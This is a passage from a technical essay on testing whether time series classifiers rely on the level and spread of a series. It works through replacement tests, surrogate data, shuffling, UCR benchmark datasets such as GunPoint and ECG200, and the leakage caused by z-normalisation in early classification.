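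That conclusion is plausible but doesn't follow from the experiment alone, because reordering a series also preserves its level, spread and highest reading. Rules A, C and E would still work after the reordering without retraining. Of these three properties, the highest reading can separate the classes even in z-normalised data. The count is also somewhat generous, because Zhang and colleagues treated accuracy as unchanged if the difference was no larger than the sum of the two standard deviations over five runs. A dataset with erratic results therefore qualified more easily.

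To make alignment less useful, they also built a version of the archive with a random number of extra readings at both ends of each series. This moves a peak from its usual position, which would break a rule that depends on the fourth reading. It would hardly affect rule D, because the extra readings start from the series' first value and drift away from it in tiny steps.

The padding also changes the spread. Adding four readings of 10 to the front of our series reduces its spread from 2 to 1.63, so anyone who uses padding to check whether a classifier depends on position should restore the original level and spread afterwards.

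### Trying a range of replacement values

A single pair of replacement values shows whether the output changes between two points, but not where or how it changes. In graded replacement, we move the level or spread in small steps and record the output at each step. The table gives the level at which each rule's output changes for the original series when we hold the spread at 1, 2 or 3.

| Rule | Spread 1 | Spread 2 | Spread 3 |
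|---|---|---|---|
| A: level above 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| B: peak before trough | never | never | never |
| C: any reading above 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| D: first reading above 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| E: level below 15 or spread above 1.5 | 15 | never | never |

For rule E, the level makes no difference when the spread is large. For rule C, the level at which the output changes falls by 2 each time the spread rises by 1. This is because the peak of this series always equals the level plus twice the spread, and rule C's output changes when the peak passes 13.

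Repeating the exercise on 17, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 exposes both C and D. Its first reading lies 2.65 spreads above the level, so rule D's critical levels are 12.35, 9.71 and 7.06 instead of 15 each time, and rule C's are 10.35, 7.71 and 5.06. The critical levels for A and E don't change.

This suggests a stricter test. If a classifier's output depends only on level and spread, the critical values must be the same for every series, whatever its shape. If they differ between series, the classifier also responds to something else, such as a peak or an early reading. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, we can compare the level at which the probability passes 0.5, or the whole probability curves. Trying 16 levels with three spreads takes 48 runs per series, which is practical for most classifiers.

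### Changing readings while level and spread stay fixed

We can instead hold level and spread fixed and change something else about the series. We can't change just one reading, because that would move the average. If we change two, their sum and the sum of their squares must both stay the same, so all we can do is swap them.

Swapping two readings is enough to distinguish rule D from the other four rules. We first raise the level of our series to 12, which gives 12, 12, 12, 16, 12, 12, 12, 8. Swapping the first and fourth readings gives 16, 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, 8. Rule D's output changes from 0 to 1, and the other four outputs stay the same.

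Rule C depends on the highest reading. A swap leaves that reading in the series, so we have to change at least three readings. In the original series, we can lower the peak from 14 to 12.31, raise the second reading from 10 to 12.31 and lower the trough from 6 to 5.38. The level is still 10 and the spread is still 2, but no reading is above 13. Rule C's output changes from 1 to 0, and the other four rules' outputs again stay the same.

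If a real classifier's output changes in such a test, the classifier depends on something besides the mean and variance. It may still use them, because a classifier can combine the mean with other information, such as the first reading.

### Shuffling the order

Randomly shuffling the readings of a series doesn't change its level or spread. It also never changes the outputs of rules A, C and E. Rule B's output changes in half of all shuffles, because the peak is as likely to land after the trough as before it.

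Rule D's output never changes on the original series, since no reading is above 15. On the version with level 12, it changes in one shuffle out of eight, when the reading of 16 lands first. An unchanged output on one series therefore doesn't prove that order is irrelevant to the classifier.

Shuffling also can't distinguish rule C from rule A, because it preserves every reading and therefore the mean and variance. If a classifier's output doesn't change after shuffling, it may depend on the level, the spread, the maximum, the median or anything else we can calculate from an unordered list.

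*Beyond Mean Frametime* (2026) used shuffling to find out why recordings of frame times, the intervals between successive images, differ between groups of virtual reality headsets. The study described each recording by 24 features: catch22 plus the mean and standard deviation. In one set of recordings, 41 of the 45 pairs of headset groups differed significantly before shuffling and 29 did afterwards. The order of the frames thus accounts for only some of the differences. Shuffling can't change the mean and standard deviation, so they probably explain part of what remained, but other features of the distribution may too.

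Shuffling the inputs of a trained classifier tests whether it relies on order, while retraining it on shuffled data tests whether it can solve the task without order. *EBES* (2024), a benchmark for event sequences, took the second approach and trained a recurrent network from scratch with and without permuted sequences. Permuting clearly lowered accuracy on some datasets, including hospital records and spoken digits, but order mattered less than expected on the real-world data overall. A network trained on ordered data may still rely on order when the task doesn't require it, which shuffling its inputs would reveal.

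### Surrogate data

Physicists developed a more general form of shuffling while looking for chaos in measurements. Theiler, Eubank and colleagues (1992), in *Testing for nonlinearity in time series*, start with a simple explanation for a series, for example that its readings are independent random numbers. They then generate many artificial series, called surrogates, that share chosen properties with the original but are otherwise random, and calculate the same statistic for the original and each surrogate. If the original's value lies far outside the range of the surrogates' values, they reject the explanation.

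One of their examples shows why the comparison is necessary. They sampled a simulated chaotic process too densely and estimated its dimension, a measure of complexity that is low for simple chaotic systems. The estimate was low, which seemed to indicate chaos. But the non-chaotic surrogates also produced low estimates, so the result came from the strong correlation between neighbouring readings. With more widely spaced samples and a better calculation, the original differed clearly from its surrogates.

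A surrogate test of a classifier uses the classifier's output as the statistic. The surrogate keeps the level and spread of the series and changes its shape, which is the reverse of what a replacement does. The tester decides how much else the surrogate should keep.

Shuffles keep all the readings but scramble their order. Fourier surrogates keep the size of every wave in the series but shift each wave in time by a random amount. They therefore preserve the mean, the variance and the power at each frequency, but not the individual readings.

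Our series is its level plus two waves, one with a single cycle and one with three. Each wave swings 2 above and below the level, and they crest together at the fourth reading, which produces the peak of 14. Shifting the waves by different amounts gives, for example, 12, 10, 12, 7.17, 8, 10, 8, 12.83. The level is still 10 and the spread 2. No reading is above 13, so rule C now outputs 0, while the outputs of A and E stay the same. This surrogate separates rules that shuffling cannot. It also changes the output of rule B, because the trough now comes before the peak.

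Theiler and colleagues also devised surrogates that keep every reading and approximately preserve the frequencies. Their method replaces the readings with normally distributed numbers in the same rank order, shifts the waves of that new series, and arranges the original readings in the resulting order. Schreiber and Schmitz found in *Surrogate time series* that this can flatten the frequency spectrum, as it did for a patient's breathing rate. They fix this by correcting the wave sizes and the readings in turn until neither changes. If shuffling changes a classifier's output but these refined surrogates don't, the classifier may depend on the readings and their frequencies but not on their exact arrangement.

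Schreiber and Schmitz base the number of surrogates on a test that ranks the original among them. With 39 surrogates, an original that is no different from them has a 1 in 40 chance of ranking highest and the same chance of ranking lowest, so a result at either extreme is significant at the 5% level. This test works when the classifier outputs probabilities, but not when it outputs only 0 or 1, because most ranks would be tied. For 0 or 1 outputs, it is better to report how often the output changes.

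An insignificant result is only weak evidence that an effect is absent. Schreiber and Schmitz compared monthly values of a climate index from 1866 to 1994 with 99 surrogates and couldn't distinguish the index from the surrogates by its predictability. They thought the most likely explanation was that the climate is nonlinear but a single index captures too little of it to show this. Similarly, a classifier may depend on a feature that the tested series lacks, as rule D does when no reading is above 15.

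Fourier surrogates can also produce false alarms. The method treats a series as repeating forever, so a difference between the last and first readings acts as a sudden jump. Shifting the waves spreads that jump over the whole surrogate as fine ripples, which a classifier may respond to. Schreiber and Schmitz recommend cutting the series so that its ends match, but many classifiers accept only series of one length. For these, the tester can choose series whose ends already match or use shuffles instead.

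Running several checks further raises the risk of a false alarm. When there is nothing to find, five independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one false alarm in 23% of cases. Theiler and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold when using several statistics, but note that the formal correction is usually harsher than necessary because the tests overlap.

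## Gesture and insect recordings that mean and spread alone can classify

A classifier can tell real classes apart by level and spread only if the classes differ in them. Henderson and colleagues checked how often they do, using the 128 datasets in the UCR archive as of February 2023. They reduced every series to its mean and standard deviation and trained a linear support vector machine on these two numbers. If we plot each series with its mean on one axis and its standard deviation on the other, this classifier separates two classes with a straight line. It has no information about peaks, rhythms or the order of the readings.

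For each dataset, the experiment used the archive's own training and test split and 29 random splits with the same class proportions. The classifier beat chance on 69 of the 128 datasets. On two of them, GunPointOldVersusYoung and InsectEPGRegularTrain, it made no errors.

The figure of 69 is a little uncertain. With 128 tests at the 5% level, about six would succeed by luck even if mean and spread were uninformative in every dataset. The count also depends on the definition of chance. If chance is one divided by the number of classes, a classifier that always picks the most common class beats it on any unbalanced dataset. Neither problem affects the two perfect scores.

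Henderson and colleagues then added the 22 catch22 features, which describe properties such as periodic patterns and autocorrelation. Accuracy rose by an average of 33.7 percentage points on the 124 datasets where they could calculate these features, so mean and spread alone are usually far from sufficient. But on 45 of the 124, they found no statistically significant difference. The extra features may still have helped there, since a small or noisy dataset can hide a real gain.

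In *Back to Basics*, Dhariyal, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2023) treated each series in 109 datasets as a row in a table, with one column per reading, and trained four standard models that ignore the order of the columns. On about 19% of the datasets, the best of these did at least as well as the best of three leading time series classifiers from the ROCKET family. But the four models could also learn from the reading at one fixed position, so this result is weaker evidence about level and spread than the result from the two-number baseline.

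Removing a series' level and spread can still leave information that doesn't depend on the order of its readings. Henderson and Fulcher z-normalised every series, then described each one by 101 quantiles, the values below which 0%, 1%, 2% and so on of its readings fall. On four datasets, including one of olive oils and one of meats, these quantiles outperformed all six specialised feature collections in the study.

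### The GunPoint recordings

GunPointOldVersusYoung belongs to a family of datasets that show the same movement. Faouzi's *Loading the GunPoint dataset* describes the original recordings, in which actors either drew a replica gun from a hip holster, pointed it at a target for about a second and put it back, or did the same with just an index finger. The archive contains the horizontal position of the right hand in each video frame. It omits the vertical position, which was highly correlated with the horizontal one.

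The original recordings date from 2003 and show one woman and one man. In 2018, Dau and colleagues filmed the same two people again with a smartphone, at 30 frames per second for five seconds per movement. They combined the old and new recordings into three datasets:

| Dataset | What the classifier must tell apart | What varies within each class |
|---|---|---|
| GunPointAgeSpan | Gun or finger | Actor and year |
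| GunPointMaleVersusFemale | Man or woman | Action and year |
| GunPointOldVersusYoung | 2003 or 2018 | Actor and action |

Henderson and colleagues attribute the perfect score on GunPointOldVersusYoung to the actors' bodies. They say the "young" series have a lower mean and vary less, which is consistent with a shorter actor who has a shorter arm. But this explanation can't be right if both classes contain the same two adults, as Dau and colleagues say they do.

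A change of camera is a more likely explanation. Suppose a hand is 200 pixels from the edge of the picture for four seconds while resting, and 400 pixels from it for one second while pointing. If we ignore the time it takes to move, the level is 240 and the spread is 80. The table shows how three changes would affect these numbers.

| Change | Resting position | Pointing position | Level | Spread |
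|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 400 | 240 | 80 |
| The arm reaches a quarter further | 200 | 450 | 250 | 100 |
| The camera has 50% more pixels across the same view | 300 | 600 | 360 | 120 |
| The camera turns and shifts the picture by 50 pixels | 250 | 450 | 290 | 80 |

A longer arm and a sharper camera both raise the mean and the spread, so the direction of the difference doesn't show which caused it. Dau and colleagues tried to keep the two sessions alike, but they mention equipment and processing as possible differences, along with the actors' ageing. A classifier with a perfect score on this dataset may therefore have learnt to recognise a camera setup.

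Arm length could help more in GunPointMaleVersusFemale, where the classes are two different people. The two-number baseline did not reach 100% there, perhaps because each class mixes two sessions with different levels and spreads. In GunPointAgeSpan, the difference between sessions only adds irrelevant variation, because both classes contain recordings from both years. The same difference in level can therefore separate the classes perfectly in one task without helping in another, even when both tasks use the same recordings.

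Henderson and colleagues warn that their perfect score may be misleading because it depends on the exact calibration of the camera. They cite earlier tests in which accuracy fell sharply after a tilt of only about 1.9 degrees.

### The voltage of a feeding insect

The insect recordings come from the electrical penetration graph (EPG), a technique used since the 1960s to study how insects with piercing mouthparts feed (Dinh, Kunk and colleagues, 2025, *Machine learning for automated electrical penetration graph analysis of aphid feeding behavior*). Researchers connect the insect and the plant in an electrical circuit, which closes when the mouthparts enter the plant, and record the voltage.

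According to HySonLab's *DiscoEPG*, a software library for analysing these recordings, the voltage of a feeding aphid is positive while the tip of its mouthparts is between the plant's cells and negative while it is inside a cell. The average voltage over a stretch of recording therefore indicates where the insect is probing. This is useful to know because sucking insects transmit plant diseases as they feed. In *Machine Learning for Characterization of Insect Vector Feeding*, Willett, George and colleagues (2016) trained a program to recognise the feeding patterns involved in spreading citrus greening disease.

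Henderson and colleagues report that each class in InsectEPGRegularTrain has a characteristic mean voltage. If the cause is the same as in aphids, this voltage level is a legitimate clue, since it reflects what the insect is doing. Z-normalising each recording would remove that clue, so this may well be one of the rare cases in which Dau and colleagues accept that normalisation is a bad idea.

Even a legitimate clue depends on calibration. *Sclerenchymatous ring as a barrier to phloem feeding by Asian citrus psyllid* describes a typical setup, with each insect attached to a fine gold wire with silver paint, a second electrode in the soil and the amplifier set to a gain of 50. Suppose two kinds of feeding give average readings of 1 and 2 volts at this setting, and a classifier separates them at 1.5 volts. At a gain of 100, the averages become 2 and 4 volts, and the classifier assigns both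 kinds to the second class. A boundary at zero volts would still work after the change of gain, but not after a drift in the zero point.

Spread can be a legitimate clue too. Henderson and colleagues describe the task of distinguishing recordings of electrical brain activity during epilepsy from recordings of people with their eyes open. Other researchers had applied wavelets and multi-layer neural networks to it, but the standard deviation alone separates the two classes completely. Large voltage swings are a plausible sign of epileptic activity, provided the recording equipment didn't differ between the groups.

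### Brain scans of people with schizophrenia

Henderson and colleagues also tested their baseline on brain scans of 166 people, 48 of whom had schizophrenia. Each person's scan had one series for each of 82 brain regions, with 152 readings that tracked changes in blood oxygen while the person rested. Taking the mean and standard deviation of each series gave 164 numbers per person.

A linear classifier trained on these numbers had a balanced accuracy of 67.5%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for the two groups, so guessing gives 50%. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here because a program that called everyone healthy would be right for 118 of the 166 people, or 71%, while detecting nobody with schizophrenia.

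Adding the catch22 features for every region lowered the balanced accuracy to 63.6%, even though the larger set included all 164 original numbers. The classifier had to learn from 1,968 numbers per person with fewer than 166 people to train on, which makes it easy to mistake chance patterns for real ones. The drop therefore doesn't show that the timing of brain activity contains no information about schizophrenia.

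The 67.5% also does not show that the illness itself changes the level or spread of these signals. The people with schizophrenia were on average five years older than the others, and 25% of them were women, compared with 46.6% of the healthy group. If age or sex affects the signals, the classifier may have partly relied on that effect.

### Information that is available and information that a classifier uses

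A high score for the two-number baseline shows that level and spread are enough to separate the classes, but not that another classifier uses them. Suppose the 2018 camera also produced smoother curves than the old one. One classifier could then identify the session by a recording's level and another by its smoothness, and both could score 100%.

Dhariyal and colleagues report that six of their seven classifiers averaged 99% accuracy or more on the archive's two insect EPG datasets. These accuracies don't show whether each of the six uses the mean voltage, the shape of the signal, or both.

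The seventh, ridge regression, averaged only 82%, although it can calculate a mean by weighting every reading equally. Part of the shortfall may come from the second dataset, which has a smaller training set and where the two-number baseline also scored below 100%. Still, a classifier that can compute a useful statistic clearly doesn't always make full use of it.

A low baseline score isn't conclusive either. Suppose all series have the same spread, but the level is either 0 or 10 in class A and 5 in class B. No single cut-off separates the classes, so a linear classifier fails, but a classifier with two cut-offs gets every series right. Level may also matter only in combination with shape, for instance if a peak indicates one class at a high level and the other class at a low level.

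### Testing a particular classifier on these recordings

To test whether a particular classifier uses mean and spread, we could replace those two values in each test recording with the values from a recording of the other class. None of the studies above ran this test, so what follows is a proposal.

On GunPointOldVersusYoung, we would take a 2003 recording that the classifier labels correctly and give it the mean and spread of a randomly drawn 2018 recording, the donor. Both values should come from the same donor so that the pair occurs in real data. As a control, we would repeat this with a donor from 2003. The table shows three possible results, using invented numbers.

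| Predictions that change with a 2003 donor | Predictions that change with a 2018 donor | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | Level, spread or something that changes with them decides the prediction |
| 0% | 0% | Other properties are enough to keep the prediction the same |
| 50% | 50% | The classifier is sensitive to differences in level or spread that have nothing to do with the class |

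The first result would be good evidence that the classifier uses the replaced statistics, because its predictions change only when the new values belong to the other class. But a classifier that uses only the hand's resting position in the first frame could give the same result, so we would also need to swap readings as described earlier.

The second result would not prove that the classifier ignores level and spread. An altered recording has the shape of one session and the level and spread of the other, and the shape may outweigh them. If the probability of the correct class falls from 0.99 to 0.70, level and spread have some influence even though no prediction changes.

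For the insect data, we would replace only the level, using donors from each other class in turn, and count how often the prediction changes to the donor's class. This is more informative than counting all changes, because a damaged recording could be misclassified as any other class.

Retraining the classifier on z-normalised recordings would show whether it can classify them without their mean and spread, but not whether it relies on these statistics when they are available.

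### ECG200 and the sum of squares

ECG200 contains 200 recordings of single heartbeats, each with 96 readings, and the task is to tell normal heartbeats from those of people with a heart attack. *Accuracy Improvement for Fully Convolutional Networks via Selective Augmentation* (2021) describes the series as already z-normalised, but Bagnall and colleagues report that the sum of squares of a series predicts its class perfectly. A mistake in preparing the data may have caused this.

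Correct z-normalisation rules this out because, for any series of n readings,

sum of squares = n × (level² + spread²)

With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, every heartbeat in ECG200 should have a sum of squares of 96, whatever its shape.

Bagnall and colleagues don't say what went wrong, but a small inconsistency in the normalisation would be enough. Dividing by n − 1 when calculating the standard deviation gives a normalised series with a sum of squares of n − 1, which is 95 for these heartbeats, while dividing by n gives 96. If one class had been normalised with the first formula and the other with the second, a cut-off at 95.5 would classify every heartbeat correctly.

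An ordinary classifier could easily miss such a clue. The spreads of the two classes would be 0.995 and 1, which would put two heartbeats of identical shape, one from each class, only 0.05 apart in Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences between readings). Two heartbeats with a correlation of 0.9 are about 4.4 apart because of their shapes alone, so a nearest-neighbour classifier would rely almost entirely on shape. Dau and colleagues report that such a classifier mislabels 12% of the ECG200 test series. If their copy had the flaw, the classifier made these errors even though spread alone could have separated the classes perfectly.

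There is little evidence for the flaw, however. Bagnall and colleagues mention it in the introduction to their 2016 paper without giving figures or citing an earlier source. Henderson and Fulcher repeat the claim in 2026, but they cite the later journal version of the same paper, so this isn't independent confirmation.

The two-number baseline's result on ECG200 gives some reason to doubt that the flaw is still there. If every series has a mean of 0, a cut-off for the sum of squares is also a cut-off for the spread. Henderson and colleagues rescaled both numbers before training, so even a half-percent difference should have been easy to find, yet their classifier did not reach 100% accuracy. Someone may have corrected the data by 2023, or the means may not be exactly 0 and the boundary between the classes may be curved. Anyone with the dataset can check by calculating the 200 sums of squares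 and comparing them between the classes.

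## Early classifiers tested on shifted gesture recordings

ECG200 and GunPoint are also often used to test early classifiers, which assign a class before a series is complete. *TEASER* (Schäfer, 2019) describes the aim as classifying a series as accurately as possible from as few readings as possible. These goals conflict because waiting provides more information but delays the decision. *TEASER* measures earliness as the average share of a series used before deciding, so a decision after 53 of GunPoint's 150 readings has an earliness of 35%. *Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Cost Regimes* (2026) combines the two goals by adding the penalty for a wrong label to the penalty for waiting.

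An early classifier learns from complete series but has to work on prefixes, the parts of series that have arrived so far. This causes trouble with z-normalised data, because the mean and standard deviation used to normalise a series come from all of its readings, including those yet to arrive. Renault, Bondu and colleagues (2024) report in *Early Classification of Time Series* that 71% of the datasets commonly used to evaluate early classifiers are z-normalised.

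### Six classifiers before and after the shift

Wu, Der and Keogh (2021), in *When is Early Classification of Time Series Meaningful?*, measured how much a shift in the mean harms early classifiers trained on GunPoint. They added a random number between −1 and 1 to each z-normalised test series, using the same number for all 150 readings in a series, which changes the mean but not the variance.

The tests covered three methods, each in two versions. ECTS finds the training series whose prefix is closest to the incoming one and assigns a label once the prefix is long enough for that neighbour's label to be considered stable. EDSC finds short segments typical of one class and assigns a label when the incoming series comes close enough to one of them. Reliable classification, which Parrish, Anderson and colleagues (2013) developed, estimates how the series will probably continue and assigns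 a label once the complete series seems likely enough to receive the same one.

| Method | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, shifted | Correct labels lost, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECTS | 86.7% | 68.7% | 27 |
| Relaxed ECTS | 86.7% | 68.7% | 27 |
| EDSC-CHE | 94.7% | 62.7% | 48 |
| EDSC-KDE | 95.3% | 58.7% | 55 |
| Reliable classification | 90.0% | 70.0% | 30 |
| Reliable classification, LDG version | 91.3% | 71.3% | 30 |

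GunPoint has two classes, so random guessing is about 50% accurate. EDSC-KDE, the most accurate method before the shift, was close to that afterward, with 88 of 150 labels correct (59%). Random guessing would get at least 88 correct about 2% of the time.

Every accuracy in the table corresponds to a whole number of test series, so the results probably come from a single set of random shifts rather than an average over many. This makes the exact figures somewhat uncertain, but losses of 27 to 55 correct labels are too large to be explained by which random shifts were drawn. The table also omits when each method made its decision, and the shift may have caused some of the errors by triggering a decision too early.

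Wu and colleagues compare the shift to tilting the camera up or down by about 1.9 degrees, or to replacing an actor with a slightly taller one. If the series contain the hand's horizontal position, as Faouzi describes, turning the camera sideways would be a closer match. Even a small camera movement can shift the data substantially, since a shift of 1 equals the whole spread of a series. In the earlier example of the pointing hand, the spread was 80 pixels, so the shift could be up to 80 pixels.

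The experiment used randomly generated shifts and didn't alter the spread. Real recordings can also vary in mean and spread, however. Wu and colleagues show a heart recording from two places on the chest, with changes that have no medical meaning. The mean changes greatly from beat to beat at one place, and the standard deviation does at the other.

### Sensitivity without use

Every complete training series had a level of 0, so the classifiers could not have learnt to tell the classes apart by that level. The random shifts were also unrelated to the class. The classifiers were therefore sensitive to the level of the series even though they could not have been using it to identify the class.

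A little algebra shows where this sensitivity comes from. Suppose a nearest-neighbour classifier compares n readings of a test series with n readings of a training series, using Euclidean distance. If we shift the test series by c, then

new squared distance = old squared distance + 2 × c × n × (level of test readings − level of training readings) + n × c²

If both series are complete and z-normalised, their means are both 0 and the middle term disappears. The last term is the same for every training series, so it doesn't change which one is nearest. A classifier of this kind that used only complete series would therefore make the same predictions with or without the shift.

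Wu and colleagues make the simpler point that ordinary nearest-neighbour classification z-normalises each series first, which removes the shift. The algebra shows that this step is unnecessary on complete GunPoint series. Rakthanmanon and colleagues found that their nearest-neighbour classifier did much worse after random shifts. This is consistent with the algebra because they used dynamic time warping and shifted each series in the dataset by its own random amount, so the last term differed between training series.

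The middle term matters for prefixes. A prefix of a z-normalised series can have any level, and this level usually differs between training series, so a shift brings the test prefix closer to some training prefixes than to others. If all training prefixes of a given length had the same level, a shift would not change which one was nearest. Assuming ECTS measures Euclidean distance, its loss of accuracy must therefore come from differences in level between the training prefixes.

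EDSC has an additional weakness because it requires a match within a fixed distance. A shift of 0.5 moves a perfectly matching segment of 20 readings 2.2 units away (0.5 × √20). The series may then match no segment, or match one from the wrong class. This could explain why the two versions of EDSC lost 32 and 37 percentage points while the other methods lost 18 to 20, though nobody has tested this.

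### How a prefix gives away the future

The level of a prefix can help identify the class even when the level of the complete series cannot. Suppose the hand from the earlier example always rests at 200 pixels and points at 400. In class A it points for one of the five seconds, and in class B for two. The hand is at rest during the first second in both classes, so camera footage of that second can't distinguish them.

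After z-normalisation, they look different from the first frame:

| Class | Level before normalisation | Spread before normalisation | Resting position after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: points for one second | 240 | 80 | −0.50 |
| B: points for two seconds | 280 | 98 | −0.82 |

The longer the hand later points, the higher the mean of the complete series and the further the resting position lies below it. A classifier with a boundary at −0.66 would label every series correctly after a single reading, because the normalised value of that reading depends on the readings that follow. It would be useless on a live recording, where the first reading is 200 pixels in both classes.

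The readings of a z-normalised series sum to zero, so if the first half averages −0.6, the second half must average 0.6. Renault and colleagues describe a similar leak through the variance. A normalised series that varies little at the beginning must vary a lot later for its overall variance to reach 1.

A random shift makes this clue unreliable. With a boundary at −0.66, a series from class A crosses it if the shift is below −0.16, and one from class B crosses it if the shift is above 0.16. If all shifts between −1 and 1 are equally likely, this happens to 42% of the series, and accuracy falls from 100% to 58%. The classifier does use level, specifically the level of the prefix relative to the mean of the complete series.

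The drop in the GunPoint experiment therefore has two possible causes. The classifiers may have used the leaked information, or they may have relied on shape but measured similarity in a way that a change of level disrupts. Wu and colleagues provide some evidence that the leak was unnecessary, because the shape of a prefix is enough to do well on this dataset. They z-normalised every GunPoint prefix using only its own readings, for lengths from 20 to 150, and got lower error rates than most of those reported in papers on early classification.

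One reason is that the actors followed a metronome that beeped every five seconds. After each beep they waited about a second, moved for about two and then rested. The classes differ mainly in the fumbling as the actor draws the gun, which happens near the start, and the last second or two contain almost no information. A classifier that decides early on GunPoint may only be skipping this uninformative part of the recording.

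We could adapt the donor test from the previous section to find out whether a particular early classifier uses the level of the prefix. We would replace only the level of the test prefix, using levels from training prefixes of the same length, say 53 readings. Random shifts can't show whether the classifier uses the level or is merely sensitive to it, because they ignore how the levels of real prefixes are distributed.

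### Normalising only the readings that have arrived

TEASER, the early classifier that Schäfer's paper introduces, avoids the leak by cutting each training series to the prefix length before z-normalising it, so later readings cannot influence the result. This procedure also makes the classifier invariant to shifts. Wu and colleagues exempt TEASER from their criticism for this reason, and say they warned its developers about the problem before publication.

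Normalising each prefix separately changes a reading's value each time the prefix grows. In the prefix 2, 4, the second reading becomes 1 after z-normalisation, but in 2, 4, 4, 6 it becomes 0. Renault and colleagues warn that this can make classification harder for a single classifier that handles prefixes of every length. TEASER reduces the problem by training a separate classifier for each length. Short prefixes can also be nearly flat, for example while an actor's hand is still at rest, and normalising them magnifies noise.

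Normalising each prefix also discards the absolute level of the signal, even when it matters. A boiler alarm, to adapt an example from Wu and colleagues, has to respond to the pressure itself. *Early Time-Series Classification Algorithms* (2022) calls TEASER's built-in normalisation a possible major issue for early classification.

Invariance also does not guarantee that a classifier will work on a continuous stream. Wu and colleagues inserted GunPoint recordings between long stretches of random data and ran TEASER on the combined series. TEASER produced thousands of false alarms for every correct detection.

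### The reply from other researchers

Wu and colleagues concluded that early classification as commonly defined may not be a meaningful problem. Besides the leak, they objected that many harmless patterns begin just like the ones a classifier is meant to detect, and that deciding early often gains little. A heartbeat in one dataset lasts about half a second, so recognising it after 64% of the readings saves 0.18 seconds.

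Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues (2021), in *Early Classification of Time Series is Meaningful*, replied that a small gain only means that waiting does little harm in that case. Half an hour can be critical when a power company must start a thermal plant before a peak in demand. They also argued that a classifier trained on ambiguous beginnings can learn to wait.

They largely conceded the point on normalisation, accepting that it leaks information about the rest of the series and casts doubt on the accuracies reported for some methods. They recommended excluding z-normalised datasets from comparisons. But they called these datasets "few", which is hard to reconcile with the 71% figure that three of them later published with Renault.

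They also argued that the leak doesn't invalidate the whole field, because methods that don't measure similarity between series don't require normalised data. This is true, but such methods can still be sensitive to level when trained on normalised data. For example, both versions of reliable classification lost 20 percentage points in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, although Renault and colleagues list the method as using discriminant analysis and support vector machines rather than nearest neighbours.

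### A comparison on 35 datasets

Renault and colleagues later examined the effect of normalisation on a larger scale. They collected 35 datasets that were not z-normalised, made a copy of each and z-normalised every complete series in the copy. They then used both versions to train and test nine methods for timing the decision, all with MiniRocket as the underlying classifier.

Each method's score was its average cost, a metric that combines errors and delay. With a weight of 0.8 on errors and 0.2 on delay, a correct label halfway through a series scores 0.1 (0.2 × 0.5), and a wrong one at the same point scores 0.9 (0.8 + 0.1). The evaluation used eleven weights between 0 and 1.

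If the leak gave the methods a large advantage, their costs should have been lower on the normalised copies. At a weight of 0.8, eight of the nine methods had a higher average cost there, though most of the differences were small. For one method, Calimera, the difference was 0.013 and not statistically significant. It did better on the raw version of 25 datasets, worse on 9 and equally well on one. Two methods, Stopping Rule and a version of TEASER, did significantly worse on the normalised data. No other weight produced a significant difference. Chance alone would produce about five significant results in 99 comparisons, so these two are weak evidence. The ranking of the methods hardly changed.

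### Why a stable ranking is compatible with a large drop

Renault and colleagues retrained each method for each version of the data, so the training and test series always had the same kind of levels, whereas Wu and colleagues trained on series with a level of 0 and tested on series with other levels. If a thermometer reads 5 degrees too high, the error doesn't harm a classifier trained on that thermometer's readings, but it may cause a classifier trained on an accurate thermometer's readings to fail.

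A ranking also doesn't show how far accuracy falls. If every method lost 20 percentage points, the order would stay the same. In the GunPoint experiment, four of the six methods kept their relative order after the shift. The LDG version of reliable classification stayed ahead of the plain one, and both stayed ahead of the two versions of ECTS, which remained tied. The two versions of EDSC dropped from the top to the bottom. Renault and colleagues left EDSC out of their comparison because it needs too much time and memory.

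Their choice of MiniRocket probably made level less important as well. MiniRocket slides patterns of nine weights along a series and adds up the weighted readings at each position. In *MINIROCKET*, Dempster, Schmidt and Webb (2020) set six of the weights to −1 and three to 2, so they add up to zero. Adding 5 to every reading therefore changes the sum by 5 × (−6 + 6) = 0. A shift can still change the sums near the ends of the series, because half of the pattern and spacing combinations add zeros beyond both ends, and those zeros don't shift with the readings. MiniRocket is also sensitive to spread, because it counts how often the sums exceed thresholds fixed during training, and doubling the spread doubles the sums but not the thresholds.

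Normalising a dataset may also have two effects that partly cancel. It leaks information about the future, which should help, but it removes real differences in level and spread between the classes, which should hurt. Renault and colleagues mention both possibilities, but their comparison measures only the net result. Training each method on a third version of the data, with every prefix z-normalised by itself, could help separate the two effects. This version would also lack the real differences but would have no leak, so better results on the fully normalised copies would point to the leak, though some of the gap could come from the noise that normalising short, flat prefixes adds.

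## Networks retrained under different normalisations

A replacement alters the inputs of a trained classifier. We can instead remove level and spread from the data by z-normalising each series separately, in both the training and test sets, and then train a new classifier. We test whether it is less accurate than the same kind of classifier trained after dataset-wide normalisation, which keeps the differences in level and spread between series.

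The retrained classifier is tested on series normalised in the same way as its training data, so unfamiliar inputs can't explain a drop in accuracy. But it is a different classifier from the original, so its accuracy doesn't directly show whether the original relied on global statistics.

### LSTM-FCN on 43 datasets

Karim, Majumdar and Darabi made this comparison in *Insights into LSTM Fully Convolutional Networks for Time Series Classification* by training two neural networks on the 43 datasets added to the UCR archive in 2018. LSTM-FCN combines a convolutional part, which slides short learned patterns along the series, with a recurrent part, which receives all the readings at once. ALSTM-FCN adds an attention mechanism, which gives some inputs more weight than others.

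They report that dataset-wide normalisation worked better on 34 of the 43 datasets for LSTM-FCN and on 30 for ALSTM-FCN. These counts must include ties. In their accuracies for 40 of the datasets, dataset-wide normalisation has 28 wins, 4 ties and 8 losses with LSTM-FCN, and 22 wins, 5 ties and 13 losses with ALSTM-FCN. Even if it won on the other three datasets, it would have only 31 and 25 wins.

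Most of the differences are small. The median gain from dataset-wide normalisation on the 40 datasets is 0.9 percentage points for LSTM-FCN and 0.5 for ALSTM-FCN. LSTM-FCN's accuracy differs by more than 5 points on only nine datasets, and it is higher with dataset-wide normalisation on seven of them. The table shows some of the largest and smallest differences.

| Dataset | LSTM-FCN, dataset-wide | LSTM-FCN, per series |
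|---|---|---|
| PigAirwayPressure | 78.9% | 42.3% |
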